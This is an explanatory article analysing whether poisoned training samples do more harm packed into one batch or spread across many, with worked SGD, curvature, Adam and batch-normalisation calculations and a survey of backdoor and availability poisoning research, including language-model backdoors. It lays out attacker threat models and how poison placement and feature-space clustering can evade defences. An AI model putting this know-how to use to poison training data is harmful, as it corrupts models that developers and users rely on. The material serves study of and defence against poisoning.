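# Why one batch of poisoned training samples can harm a model more than the same samples spread out

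## Poisoned samples, batches and the attacker's budget

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a machine-learning model's training data by inserting or modifying samples. The first known case, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The attacker doesn't have to break into any system. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes an active route, in which the attacker sends corrupted samples directly to whoever collects the data (for a chatbot or a spam filter, say), and a passive one, in which the attacker puts them on the web and waits for a scraper to collect them.

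Much of the research on poisoning concerns what the poisoned samples should contain and how many an attacker needs, but their timing also matters. Models train on data in small groups called batches, and an attacker with 100 poisoned samples could in principle put them all in one batch or put one in each of 100 batches. These two arrangements might cause different amounts of harm, and which is worse depends on the kind of training and the attacker's goal.

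### One update of a model

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer chooses a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's output is on a given sample. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. To reduce the loss, training moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far.

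Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every step would be slow, so the training program takes a batch: a group of samples whose gradients it averages to make one update. In words, the rule is

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient of the batch

Suppose a model has a single parameter, equal to 5, and a batch of four samples has gradients of 3, 1, 2 and 2, which average 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update lowers the parameter by 0.2, to 4.8. The program then computes the next batch's gradients at 4.8 rather than 5, which is why the order of the batches can affect the final model.

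This procedure is stochastic gradient descent. One pass through all the data is an epoch, and the program normally shuffles the samples before each one. Shuffling makes every batch equally likely, so the batch gradient matches the gradient of the whole dataset on average, although the gradient of any single batch can differ greatly from it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) observe in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that training relies on this randomness but practitioners rarely test or enforce it.

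Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, study models that learn from a stream and update after every example. Each batch holds one sample, so an attacker who wants to group poisoned samples together has to place them in consecutive updates.

### Two aims: lower accuracy and hidden triggers

An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used one to raise a simple spam classifier's error on test emails from 3% to 24%. They added 3% poisoned data, and the attack worked even though the defender filtered out anomalous samples before training.

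A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the first attack of this type according to NIST, researchers pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and relabelled those images as a target class. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The attacker has to poison the training data and later put the trigger into an input. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. A backdoor may barely change accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the routine monitoring that usually exposes an availability attack can miss it.

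Targeted poisoning changes the model's prediction on a few chosen inputs without any trigger. As with a backdoor, the attacker wants one specific result and prefers to leave the model's other behavior unchanged.

An availability attack can succeed by pushing the parameters far in almost any harmful direction, and a single very large update might be enough. To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to teach the model a particular association, which must then survive updates on clean data that may undo it. The best arrangement of the poisoned samples may therefore differ between the two attacks.

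Terminology varies across the literature. Lu and colleagues call attacks on general accuracy "indiscriminate", while researchers on federated learning tend to call them "untargeted". Shumailov and colleagues use "availability" mainly for attacks that slow training down, and count a loss of accuracy as a breach of "integrity".

### A budget of 100 samples

Suppose a training program divides a dataset of 10,000 samples into 100 batches of 100, so that one epoch makes 100 updates. The attacker's poisoning budget, the number of samples they can alter or insert, is 100. In this example, the attacker alters existing samples, so the dataset stays the same size.

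With concentrated poisoning, the attacker fills one batch with poisoned samples. Its poison density, the share of the batch that is poisoned, is 100%, and the other 99 batches are clean. With dispersed poisoning, the attacker puts one poisoned sample in every batch, so each batch has a density of 1% and every update includes a poisoned sample. Intermediate arrangements are possible, such as ten batches with ten poisoned samples each. A run of a few consecutive, heavily poisoned batches also counts as concentrated. In all of these arrangements, the attacker has poisoned 1% of the dataset.

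Most training runs last for more than one epoch. If the order of the samples stays fixed, the model trains on the poisoned batch once per epoch, with 99 clean updates in between. If the program reshuffles the samples after each epoch, the poisoned samples are concentrated in one batch only during the first epoch and are spread out afterwards.

### Who decides which batch a sample enters

Most contributors of data have no such choice. Someone who uploads poisoned pictures to the web cannot control how another person's machine later shuffles them. In the running example, a shuffle produces something close to dispersed poisoning, with no poisoned samples in some batches and two or three in others; the odds that all 100 end up in one batch are negligible. *MetaPoison* (2020), a study of poisoned images, adds that an attacker often cannot guarantee that all the poisoned samples will even enter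 the victim's dataset. The budget may also be small. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) searched Google Images for ten everyday categories, such as "dog" and "truck", and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The best-represented source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the category.

All of this assumes that shuffling is switched on. If the program reads a file in its stored order, a contributor who supplies 100 consecutive records fills one batch, or parts of two neighbouring batches if the records cross a batch boundary.

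Anyone who controls the data loader, the code that fetches samples and assembles the batches, can choose how the samples are arranged. Shumailov and colleagues list several places where an attacker could insert code to do this: the operating system's handling of file requests, the disk, the sampling software, the distributed storage manager, and the code that fetches data in advance. For large models, different parties may run these components. Such an attacker may not need poisoned samples. The same researchers planted a backdoor in an image classifier by choosing which genuine images to put in a batch together. The trigger worked in 91% of cases on average when the attacker had access to the model and in 68% without it, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data, though the results varied a good deal between runs.

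A source that feeds a live stream has some control over timing. Wang and Chaudhuri assume a strong attacker, who knows the entire stream and can alter a fixed number of examples anywhere in it. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) add a weaker attacker, who knows only the stream so far and can insert examples only at positions fixed in advance. They consider this attacker more realistic, since a learner may take data from a compromised source at set times. This attacker can bunch poisoned examples only where the fixed positions are close together.

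In federated learning, many devices or organisations (the clients) train a shared model without handing over their data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes a round in which the server selects some of the clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it further on local data and returns the change, and the server combines the changes, usually by averaging, to update the shared model. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that a malicious client can alter its local data freely because the server cannot see it. The client can therefore fill its own batches with poison. But it cannot choose which rounds it joins, and the server's averaging mixes its contribution with everyone else's. An attacker with several clients can concentrate their effect in one round only if the server happens to select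 those clients together.

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs its users send, for instance to help a traffic-sign classifier cope with fog. The attacker is one of these users. On a shared service, the attacker's inputs can land in the same batch as other people's, and the prediction for each input depends on the others in its batch. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports that when 5% of a batch was malicious, the attacker got the intended result in over 92% of cases on a standard set of degraded photographs. The attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) also requires the attacker's inputs to share a batch with the victim's.

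How much control such a user has over the batch is open to dispute. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, assume that the attacker cannot control the order in which poisoned samples reach the model. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, place stricter limits on the attacker. They argue that every query an attacker sends, harmless or not, should count towards the budget, because repeated queries from one user could easily set off an alert. They also rule out attackers who monopolise the stream or inject all their poison before adaptation begins. Under these conditions, a fully poisoned batch is unrealistic on a busy service, although a burst of inputs might still fill most of a batch when traffic is low.

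### A count or a percentage

Wang and Chaudhuri state the attacker's budget as a count, at most K modified examples, while Lu and colleagues state it as a fraction of the training set. In the running example, 100 samples and 1% are the same budget, but they would differ for a training set of another size.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned data is enough to describe an attacker's budget. They kept the poisoned share at 1% and enlarged the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images grew from 5 to 500. They did this for four published attacks on image classifiers, each in a set-up modelled on its original experiments. Two (feature collision and convex polytope) target a single image and use no trigger, and the other two plant backdoors.

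| Attack | Success with 5 poisoned of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

At a constant 1%, one attack went from certain success to failure in most trials, while another went from almost useless to almost certain to succeed. Tests on 500 images would therefore rank the two attacks in the opposite order from tests on 50,000. The training set-ups differed between the attacks, which could explain some of the contrast. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues ran all four attacks in the same set-up, they again found no shared trend. The success rate of convex polytope, for example, rose from 19% with 5 poisoned images to 33% with 25, then fell to 4% with 500. They concluded that attacks cannot be compared fairly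 by the percentage of poisoned data alone. For language models, the number of poisoned samples seems to be a better guide than the percentage, since the number that a backdoor requires stays nearly constant, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

A percentage can also obscure the resources an attack would need. Some studies of federated learning assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply this figure to Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so the attacker would need 250 million Android devices.

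A poisoning percentage may refer to the dataset or to a batch. The 5% in the test-time experiment above is a poison density, so calculating the total budget also requires the number of batches the attacker poisoned. The number of distinct poisoned samples can also differ from the number of times the model trains on them. Over ten epochs, a model uses the 100 poisoned samples in the running example 1,000 times in total, whereas a learner that passes over a stream once uses each sample once. Comparisons of different arrangements should therefore report the poison budget together with the dataset size, the batch size, the number of poisoned batches and the number of epochs.

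### Samples that share a batch and samples that resemble one another

"Concentrated" has a second meaning in the poisoning literature, and results about the two kinds of concentration are easy to confuse. Koh and colleagues concentrate their poison in feature space. A classifier represents each sample as a list of numbers, its features (for an email, perhaps the count of each word), and two samples are close together in feature space when their lists are similar. The researchers placed their poisoned points in a few tight clusters to get past anomaly detectors. One common detector discards any point far from its nearest neighbours, but a poisoned point with several near-copies beside it has close neighbours and passes as normal.

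Koh and colleagues proved that, for some models, this disguise need not weaken the attack. Their theorem covers support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes. It assumes that the defender accepts only points inside a fixed, convex region for each class (a region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points). If a set of poisoned points leads the defender to certain parameters, the attacker can produce the same parameters with no more points, all placed at just two locations, one for each class.

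The theorem concerns the parameters that minimise the loss over the whole training set, and these do not depend on how the samples are ordered or batched. It is therefore no evidence that poisoned samples do more harm when they share a batch. Whether the samples are similar is a separate matter from whether they share a batch. An attacker could spread 100 near-copies of one email over 100 batches, or put 100 quite different emails in a single batch. Similarity does matter when gradients are averaged within a batch, because similar samples tend to have similar gradients, which reinforce one another, while the gradients of dissimilar samples may partly cancel.

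## Calculating the effect of one poisoned batch and of the same samples spread out

If the learning rate is small enough, concentrated and dispersed poisoning have almost the same effect, because the parameters move so little during an epoch that each sample's gradient is almost the same whichever batch it is in. In the running example, each sample's gradient has a weight of one hundredth in its batch's average. When one batch holds all 100 poisoned samples, their gradients average to g, and the update moves the parameters by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. When 100 batches hold one poisoned sample each, the poisoned sample in each batch moves the parameters by about a hundredth of that, and the 100 movements add up to −ηg. The clean samples also contribute the same total in both cases.

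This result is first-order: it keeps only the terms proportional to η. Smith, Dherin and colleagues derive it for a whole epoch in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). To first order, m updates on m separate batches equal one step, m times as long, along the gradient of the whole dataset, which does not depend on how the samples are grouped. Sweeney proves in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) that reordering the same updates has no first-order effect either, and tests this by replaying training from one saved state in different orders. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the variance of the outcome grew with the fourth power of the learning rate, so the typical difference between two orders grew with the square of the learning rate, as expected if the first-order terms cancel.

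The two effects are equal only if every sample carries the same weight. If the learning rate changes during training, a fully poisoned batch moves the model further when the rate is high, while spread-out samples get roughly the average rate. An epoch may also end with a leftover batch of, say, ten samples. If the program averages over those ten, each counts for ten times as much as a sample in a batch of 100. Momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later updates, and gradient clipping also make the two effects unequal.

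### How curvature separates the two arrangements

In practice, the gradient changes as the parameters move, by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss, its second derivative. For a model with many parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, H. A step of −ηg changes the next gradient by about −ηHg.

Take two batches, one fully poisoned (gradient g_P, Hessian H_P) and one clean (g_C and H_C), with all four quantities measured at the starting parameters. Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, expands two successive updates to second order. Applied to these batches, the expansion gives the total movement:

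poisoned batch first: −η(g_P + g_C) + η² H_C g_P

clean batch first: −η(g_P + g_C) + η² H_P g_C

The first parts of the lines are equal. In the second part, the later batch's curvature acts on the movement caused by the earlier batch. If the poisoned batch comes first, the clean batch's curvature usually undoes some of the damage, but this can't happen if the poisoned batch comes last, because no batch follows it.

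The difference between the two lines, η²(H_C g_P − H_P g_C), is the learning rate squared times a quantity called the Lie bracket. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, checked the formula on small image classifiers trained on two ordinary tasks. For learning rates up to 0.01, the measured difference was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted one. Shumailov and colleagues target the same second-order term in their attacks that only reorder genuine data.

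The attacker could also mix the two kinds of sample, so that each batch is half poisoned. Assume that the poisoned samples are alike and the clean ones are alike, so the two mixed batches have the same average gradient. Averaging the formula in Roberts over the two orders of the separate batches then gives

mixed − separate = (η²/4)(H_P − H_C)(g_P − g_C)

To second order, mixing the poisoned samples with clean ones makes no difference on average if the loss has the same curvature on both. It does make a difference if, for example, the gradient from the poisoned samples is the same everywhere, while the gradient from the clean samples pulls the model back more strongly the further it has moved.

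For a full epoch, the second-order term is a sum over all pairs of batches, with the later batch's Hessian multiplying the earlier batch's gradient. Smith and colleagues average this term over every possible order of the batches. In that average, how the samples are divided into batches matters only through the sum of the squared lengths of the batches' gradients. Suppose poisoned samples have gradients of length 10, all in the same direction, and clean gradients are close to zero, as they might be late in training. If the poisoned samples fill one batch, that batch's gradient has length 10 and the sum is about 100. If they are spread evenly over 100 batches, each batch's gradient has length about 0.1 and the sum is about 1. On average, training behaves as though the loss included a small penalty proportional to this sum. The penalty affects the model only where the gradients' lengths change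 with the parameters, so a larger sum does not by itself mean more harm.

These expansions work for short stretches of training. Smith and colleagues assume that the number of batches times the learning rate is small, and call this an extreme approximation. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the Lie bracket to predict which order of two ordinary datasets would give a model the lower loss on a third. For instruction tuning, the prediction was right in 98.1% of cases after one step on each dataset and in 73.1% after 20 steps. In a separate set of 1,020 trials with a Llama language model, accuracy fell from 81.5% at 20 steps to 65.3% at 50 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Following every update is a safer way to compare the two arrangements over 100 batches.

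### One parameter over 100 updates

The numbers in this example are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model has a single parameter, w. Its loss on clean data is w²/2, which has gradient w and is lowest at w = 0. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. Every poisoned sample has a gradient of −10 whatever the value of w, so it always pushes w upwards.

With concentrated poisoning, the full batch moves w from 0 to 1.0 in one update. Each clean batch then reduces w by a tenth, to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73. With dispersed poisoning, each batch has 99 clean samples and one poisoned sample, so its average gradient is 0.99w − 0.1. In each update, the poisoned sample adds 0.01 to w and the clean samples remove slightly less than a tenth of it. The parameter rises until the two effects balance at about 0.101, and stays there as long as each batch contains a poisoned sample.

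The concentrated shift is about ten times as large as the dispersed one at first, and falls below 0.1 after 22 clean updates. The full batch does more harm than dispersed poisoning if it falls in the last 22 of the epoch's 100 positions, and less if it comes earlier. An attacker who can place the batch last can produce a final loss of 0.5, nearly a hundred times the 0.005 from dispersed poisoning. If the batch comes first, the 99 clean updates that follow reduce the shift to 0.00003.

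The expansions would have been badly wrong here. To first order, both arrangements move w by 1.0. The second-order correction for dispersed poisoning changes that estimate to −3.9, but the true value is 0.101. The corrections are large because 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.1 are far outside the range in which the approximation holds.

The break-even point depends on the learning rate, the curvature and the dispersed density. If λ is the curvature of the clean loss and ρ is the poison density under dispersed poisoning, the number of clean updates needed is roughly

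ln(ηλ/ρ) ÷ −ln(1 − ηλ)

The formula assumes that ηλ is larger than ρ and that the effect of dispersed poisoning has reached its steady level. With ηλ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, it gives a break-even point of 21.9 updates. Halving the learning rate halves the initial jump but also slows recovery, and the break-even point moves to 32 updates.

A real network's parameters can move in many directions, each with its own curvature. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) gives the general form of the 90% rule, in which each later step multiplies a sample's influence by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix. Influence fades quickly in sharply curved directions and slowly in flat ones. If the curvature in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, each clean update would keep 99.9% of the shift. After one epoch, dispersed poisoning would leave w at 0.95, and a full batch in a random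 position would do the same on average. In directions this flat, the first-order tie roughly holds for the whole epoch.

Clean training undoes earlier learning at widely varying rates. Kwapong trained small networks on one pair of handwritten digits and then on another, for several hundred updates. Accuracy on the first pair fell by 1.3 percentage points on average when the two tasks used separate outputs, and by 35 when they shared outputs. Neither task was poisoned, but the contrast suggests that a shift lasts longer when later data do not conflict with it. A backdoor might therefore last longer than an attack on general accuracy, since the backdoor's trigger is absent from clean data, while an attack on general accuracy conflicts with almost every clean sample.

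Early poison can also end up with more influence than later poison. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* reports that gradients were typically large and unstable during roughly the first 2,000 steps. Samples from that period lost much of their influence as training went on, but still ended with more than later samples. The example leaves out this effect because its poisoned samples have the same gradient throughout.

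### Equal average shifts and unequal losses

Most attackers cannot choose where the poisoned batch falls in the epoch. If every position is equally likely, the shift at the end of the epoch averages 0.100 for concentrated samples, almost the same as the 0.101 for dispersed samples. But the average loss is 0.026 for concentrated samples and 0.005 for dispersed ones, so concentrated poisoning does about five times as much harm by this measure.

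Concentrated poisoning raises the average loss more because the loss depends on the square of the shift, so a rare shift of 1.0 adds 100 times as much loss as a shift of 0.1. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The average shift is 0.1 in both cases and contributes 0.005 to the loss. Dispersed poisoning adds almost nothing further because w stays almost constant. Concentrated poisoning produces shifts anywhere from nearly 0 to 1.0, and this variation adds another 0.021.

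The same calculation works for intermediate arrangements. The table assumes that the program repeats the same order every epoch and that training stops at a random step. For a single full batch, stopping at a random step is equivalent to putting the batch at a random position in the order.

| Arrangement of 100 poisoned samples | Largest shift | Average shift | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 100 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.0263 |
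| Ten consecutive batches, 10 in each | 0.68 | 0.104 | 0.0205 |
| Ten evenly spaced batches, 10 in each | 0.15 | 0.101 | 0.0055 |
| Every batch, 1 in each | 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.0051 |

Ten consecutive batches, each at most 10% poisoned, do most of the harm of one fully poisoned batch. When the same ten batches are evenly spaced, they do barely more harm than fully dispersed poison. In this example, closeness in time matters more than how much of any one batch is poisoned, because the poison's effects accumulate before clean training can undo them.

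The average does not represent a typical run well. Concentrated poisoning does less harm than dispersed poisoning in 78 of the 100 positions, and its median loss is only about 0.00001. An attacker who gets one attempt and needs a modest but dependable effect would do better to spread out the poisoned samples. The single poisoned batch is still the greater danger to a defender, both on average and in the worst case.

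Concentrating the poison also does more harm only if training lasts long enough. Suppose the epoch has only two batches and the attacker has one batch's worth of poison. A fully poisoned batch leaves w at 0.9 if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes last, for an average loss of 0.453. Two half-poisoned batches leave w at 0.975, for a loss of 0.475. The dispersed arrangement does slightly more harm because the concentrated shift varies too little to make up for its lower average. With the same budget and learning rate, the two arrangements do equal harm in an epoch of about ten batches, and concentration does more in longer ones.

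*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a general version of the result for dispersed poison. If a share ε of the data is poisoned and evenly mixed in, and the loss is smooth with a well-defined minimum, then for small ε the parameters shift in proportion to ε and the clean loss rises in proportion to ε². For the example, the paper's formulas give a shift of 0.1 and a loss of 0.005. The paper also analyses a regression model in which poison can be rare or diluted, though across the model's coefficients rather than across batches. When data are scarce, a fraction ε of the coefficients each take an error of size τ, which raises the loss by about ετ². When data are plentiful, every coefficient takes an error of ετ, which raises the loss by (ετ)². The rare errors therefore add 1/ε times as much to the loss, for the same reason that a rare large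 shift adds more in the example.

Real language models do not follow the square rule exactly. When Halder and colleagues trained models with different shares of poisoned text, the harm to their predictions on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. The exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. The fivefold gap in the example therefore cannot be assumed to apply to a large model.

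The ranking also depends on how the tester measures harm. Loss can keep growing as the model gets worse, but a misclassified image counts as one error however far the parameters have moved. Attack success rate also levels off, since it cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the model in the example fails a test once w exceeds 0.05. Dispersed poisoning, which holds w at 0.101, then causes a failure at every stopping point, while concentrated poisoning causes one at only 29 of the 100. If the threshold is 0.2, dispersed poisoning never causes a failure and concentrated poisoning causes one at 16 points. Two studies that trained identical models could therefore rank the arrangements differently if one reported average loss and the other reported accuracy.

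### What a single update can teach

The poisoned samples in the example push with constant force, but most real samples push less as the model learns them. Suppose each poisoned sample pulls w towards 1, with gradient 10(w − 1). A full batch still moves w from 0 to 1.0, because the program evaluates all 100 samples at w = 0, where the gradient is still −10. If the same samples fill a tenth of each of ten consecutive batches, the later ones push less because w is already closer to 1. The shift then reaches 0.46, compared with 0.68 when the push was constant. The reduction is smaller for dispersed poison, which settles at 0.092 instead of 0.101, because w never gets far from 0.

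For the same reason, a full batch can overshoot. If its pull were three times as strong, the batch would move w to 3.0, well past the target of 1. An availability attack could still succeed, but the overshoot might spoil a backdoor.

Some behaviour also takes several updates to learn, because each update creates the conditions for the next. Consider a model whose output is the product of two parameters, u and v, both starting at 0.1. The attacker wants an output of 1, the loss on each poisoned sample is (1 − uv)²/2, and the clean samples have no effect on either parameter. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so both parameters change slowly while they are small and faster as they grow. At a learning rate of 0.1, the output is almost the same after one full batch (0.0121) as after 100 batches at 1% density (0.0122). At a learning rate of 5,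 it is 0.35 after the full batch and above 0.99 after the dispersed samples.

A single full batch uses only the gradient at the starting parameters, so it cannot benefit from the faster learning that becomes possible later. The study of near-constant poison counts in language models suggests that backdoors, too, may need several successive updates. The product model shows only that this is possible, so experiments are needed to determine whether it is true of a given backdoor.

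### Extra copies of a poisoned sample

An update uses the average gradient of its batch, so adding copies of a poisoned sample increases the update only until they fill the batch. In a batch of 100 with clean gradients near zero, going from 1 copy to 50 makes the average gradient 50 times as large, and going from 50 to 100 doubles it. A batch made up entirely of copies has the same average gradient whatever its size, so a batch of one poisoned sample moves the model as far as a batch of 100 copies.

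*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) describes an attack that crafts an image to make a classifier assign most other images to a class the attacker has chosen. In the simplest version, Zhao and Lao further trained a trained classifier on one poisoned image, with no clean data. They then repeated the attack at a low learning rate with copies of the image. The classifier's test error was 54.8% with one image and 41.1% with either 100 or 500 copies. The share of images that moved to the chosen class also fell, from 23.3% with one image to 16.8% with 100 copies and 16.5% with 500.

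The calculation explains only part of this result. With no clean data, every batch is fully poisoned however many copies there are. If all the copies fit in one batch, the average gradient is the same each time, so the error should not change. That agrees with the results for 100 and 500 copies, but not with the drop of nearly 14 points between 1 and 100. If the copies filled several batches, each epoch would contain more updates, which should increase the harm. Zhao and Lao do not give the batch size for this test, though they used 128 when they mixed poisoned and clean data. They also report only one figure per condition, with no measure of variation between runs, so the drop could be partly chance. They conclude that duplication does not strengthen the attack and that diversity among poisoned samples is crucial. The experiment supports the first conclusion for this attack, but it cannot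 establish the second because it did not test a varied set of poisoned images.

Their tests on mixed data give a better idea of the effect of additional updates. With half of the training images poisoned, the error was 22.3% for a set of 100 images, 70.2% for 500 and 55.4% for 1,000, compared with about 19% before the attack. If the batch size was 128 and training lasted 20 epochs, as in their main mixed-data experiment, the model received 20, 80 and 160 updates respectively. The average density of poison was the same in all three sets, so the jump in error between 100 and 500 images is probably partly due to the additional updates. But the larger sets also contained more varied poison, and the error fell between 500 and 1,000 images despite the additional updates. With 10% of the images poisoned, the error rose with the size of the set, from 19.0% to 23.8% and then 36.4%.

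## How Adam, batch normalisation and group-scored rewards change the result

The worked example used plain gradient steps, where a batch with ten times the gradient moves the parameters ten times as far. Many training programs include components that break this proportion. Adam sets the size of each update, batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, scores a model's answers against one another. All three divide by a measure of size or spread estimated from the training data. Poisoned samples can raise that measure, which limits their own effect and can weaken the effect of the clean samples.

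### Adam and a single abnormal gradient

The optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014) keeps two running averages for every parameter. If g is the current gradient and η the learning rate, each update follows the rule

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new parameter = old parameter − η × m ÷ (√v + ε)

The first moment, m, averages recent gradients, and the second moment, v, averages their squares. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, but this correction hardly matters late in training. With Kingma and Ba's default decay rates, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so updates and v the last thousand.

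Suppose a parameter's clean gradients have size 1 and random signs, so that v is 1 and m is zero on average. A fully poisoned batch then arrives with gradient M. It adds 0.1M to m, and this contribution shrinks by a tenth at each later update, so it adds up to M over time. The same batch raises v to about 1 + 0.001M². The total shift, in multiples of the learning rate, is therefore roughly

M ÷ √(1 + 0.001M²)

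A gradient of 10 raises v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, only to 1.1 and shifts the parameter by about 9.5 learning rates, almost as far as the 10 from a plain gradient step. A gradient of 100 raises v to 11 and shifts the parameter by about 30 learning rates instead of 100. The total shift cannot exceed about 32 learning rates, however large the gradient is, because a very large gradient increases the numerator and denominator of Adam's update by almost the same factor.

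A batch of poisoned samples can have a gradient 10 times as long as a clean batch's, even if no sample looks unusual on its own. If 100 clean gradients point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and their average is about a tenth as long as each of them. The average of 100 poisoned gradients that all point the same way keeps its full length. Adam with its default settings barely reduces the effect of such a batch.

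Large language model training often uses a lower β₂. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) lists 0.95 for Llama 2 and 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. At that setting, a new gradient has fifty times as much weight in v as it does at 0.999. A gradient of 10 then shifts the parameter by 4.9 times the learning rate, and a gradient of 100 shifts it by 5.8 times, which is about the maximum.

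Spreading the poison out avoids most of this reduction. The table shows the total shift, in multiples of the learning rate, caused by poison with a combined gradient of 100. It excludes any repair by clean data.

| Arrangement | Plain gradient steps | Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | Adam, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch with gradient 100 | 100 | 30 | 5.8 |
| Ten consecutive batches, 10 from poison in each | 100 | 74 | 20 |
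| 100 batches, 1 from poison in each | 100 | 97 | 74 |

With plain gradient steps, the three arrangements have the same effect, as in the first-order calculation. With Adam, concentrating the poison in one extreme batch loses most of its effect. At Adam's default setting, a run of ten batches keeps about three quarters of the effect and still leaves clean training little time to undo it. A short run may therefore do more harm than a single full batch when the poisoned gradients are very large.

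Other work puts limits on Adam's response to isolated gradients, and these limits depend on the decay rates. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a single step can never be longer than 7.27 times the learning rate at the default setting, or 1.16 times with β₂ at 0.95, whatever the sequence of gradients. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives a looser bound on the total movement when non-zero gradients are rare. In *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (2026), Patitucci and Mokhtari prove that the response to one large gradient followed by normal ones stays bounded if β₂ is greater than β₁². Both settings in the table meet this condition. A program with β₁ = 0.99 and β₂ = 0.95 would not, because the abnormal gradient would decay more slowly in m than in v, and the later steps could grow with the size of the spike.

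### Slower repair after the poisoned batch

A poisoned batch also slows the clean updates that would repair the damage. After a gradient of 100 at the default setting, √v is 3.3, so clean steps are less than a third of their normal length. The excess in v takes about 700 updates to halve, and clean steps are still only half their normal length 1,200 updates after the poisoned batch.

If the clean batches pull the parameter back with an average gradient of 0.5, plain gradient steps need 200 updates to undo a shift of 100 learning rates. Adam has a shift of only 30 learning rates to undo, but it still needs about 190 updates because it shrinks the clean steps by almost the same factor as the poisoned one. With β₂ at 0.95, clean steps start at only 1/22 of their normal length, but v recovers quickly and the repair takes about 80 updates.

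Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, simulated a similar case by inserting one gradient of size 10 among gradients averaging 0.1. Adam's first moment took about 50 steps to recover, while the second was still inflated after more than 200. They also found gradient spikes of up to 1,000 times the typical size when training small language models on ordinary text. Setting the spiked gradients to zero improved the final predictions of a 60-million-parameter model. Nobody had poisoned this text, so the experiment shows only that brief spikes can do lasting harm. It also can't separate the spikes' direct harm from the harm done by the slower learning that follows.

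### Parameters that clean data barely use

Adam keeps a separate v for each parameter. A parameter that responds mainly to a backdoor's trigger may receive almost no gradient from clean data, so its v is close to zero. At the default setting, a single poisoned gradient of any size well above ε then moves the parameter by the full 32 times the learning rate.

Repeated poison moves such a parameter much further. If 100 consecutive batches each contribute the same small gradient, the total shift is about 500 learning rates, because v takes hundreds of updates to adjust to the gradient's size. Miahi and Belilovsky simulated this pattern as a long run of near-zero gradients followed by large ones. The step length peaked at 6.57 learning rates after 12 large gradients, then fell back towards 1.

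This gives dispersed poisoning a considerable advantage for some backdoors, but 500 is probably too high in practice because poisoned gradients shrink as the model learns the trigger. Parameters whose gradients are usually this small may also be uncommon. When Miahi and Belilovsky fine-tuned language models with reinforcement learning, about 99% of the gradient's entries were non-zero at each step, though some could still have been very small.

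### Batch normalisation and the clean samples in a poisoned batch

Batch normalisation lets poison affect clean samples more directly than Adam does, since with Adam the effect comes only through the updates. For each channel, one of the signals inside the network, the program computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch. It replaces every value x with (x − μ) ÷ σ, then applies a learned scale and offset. As *Batch Renormalization* (2017) points out, a sample's normalised values therefore depend on the other samples in its batch.

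Take a channel where clean samples have mean 0 and variance 1, and poisoned samples have mean 10 and variance 1. If the poison density is ρ, the batch has

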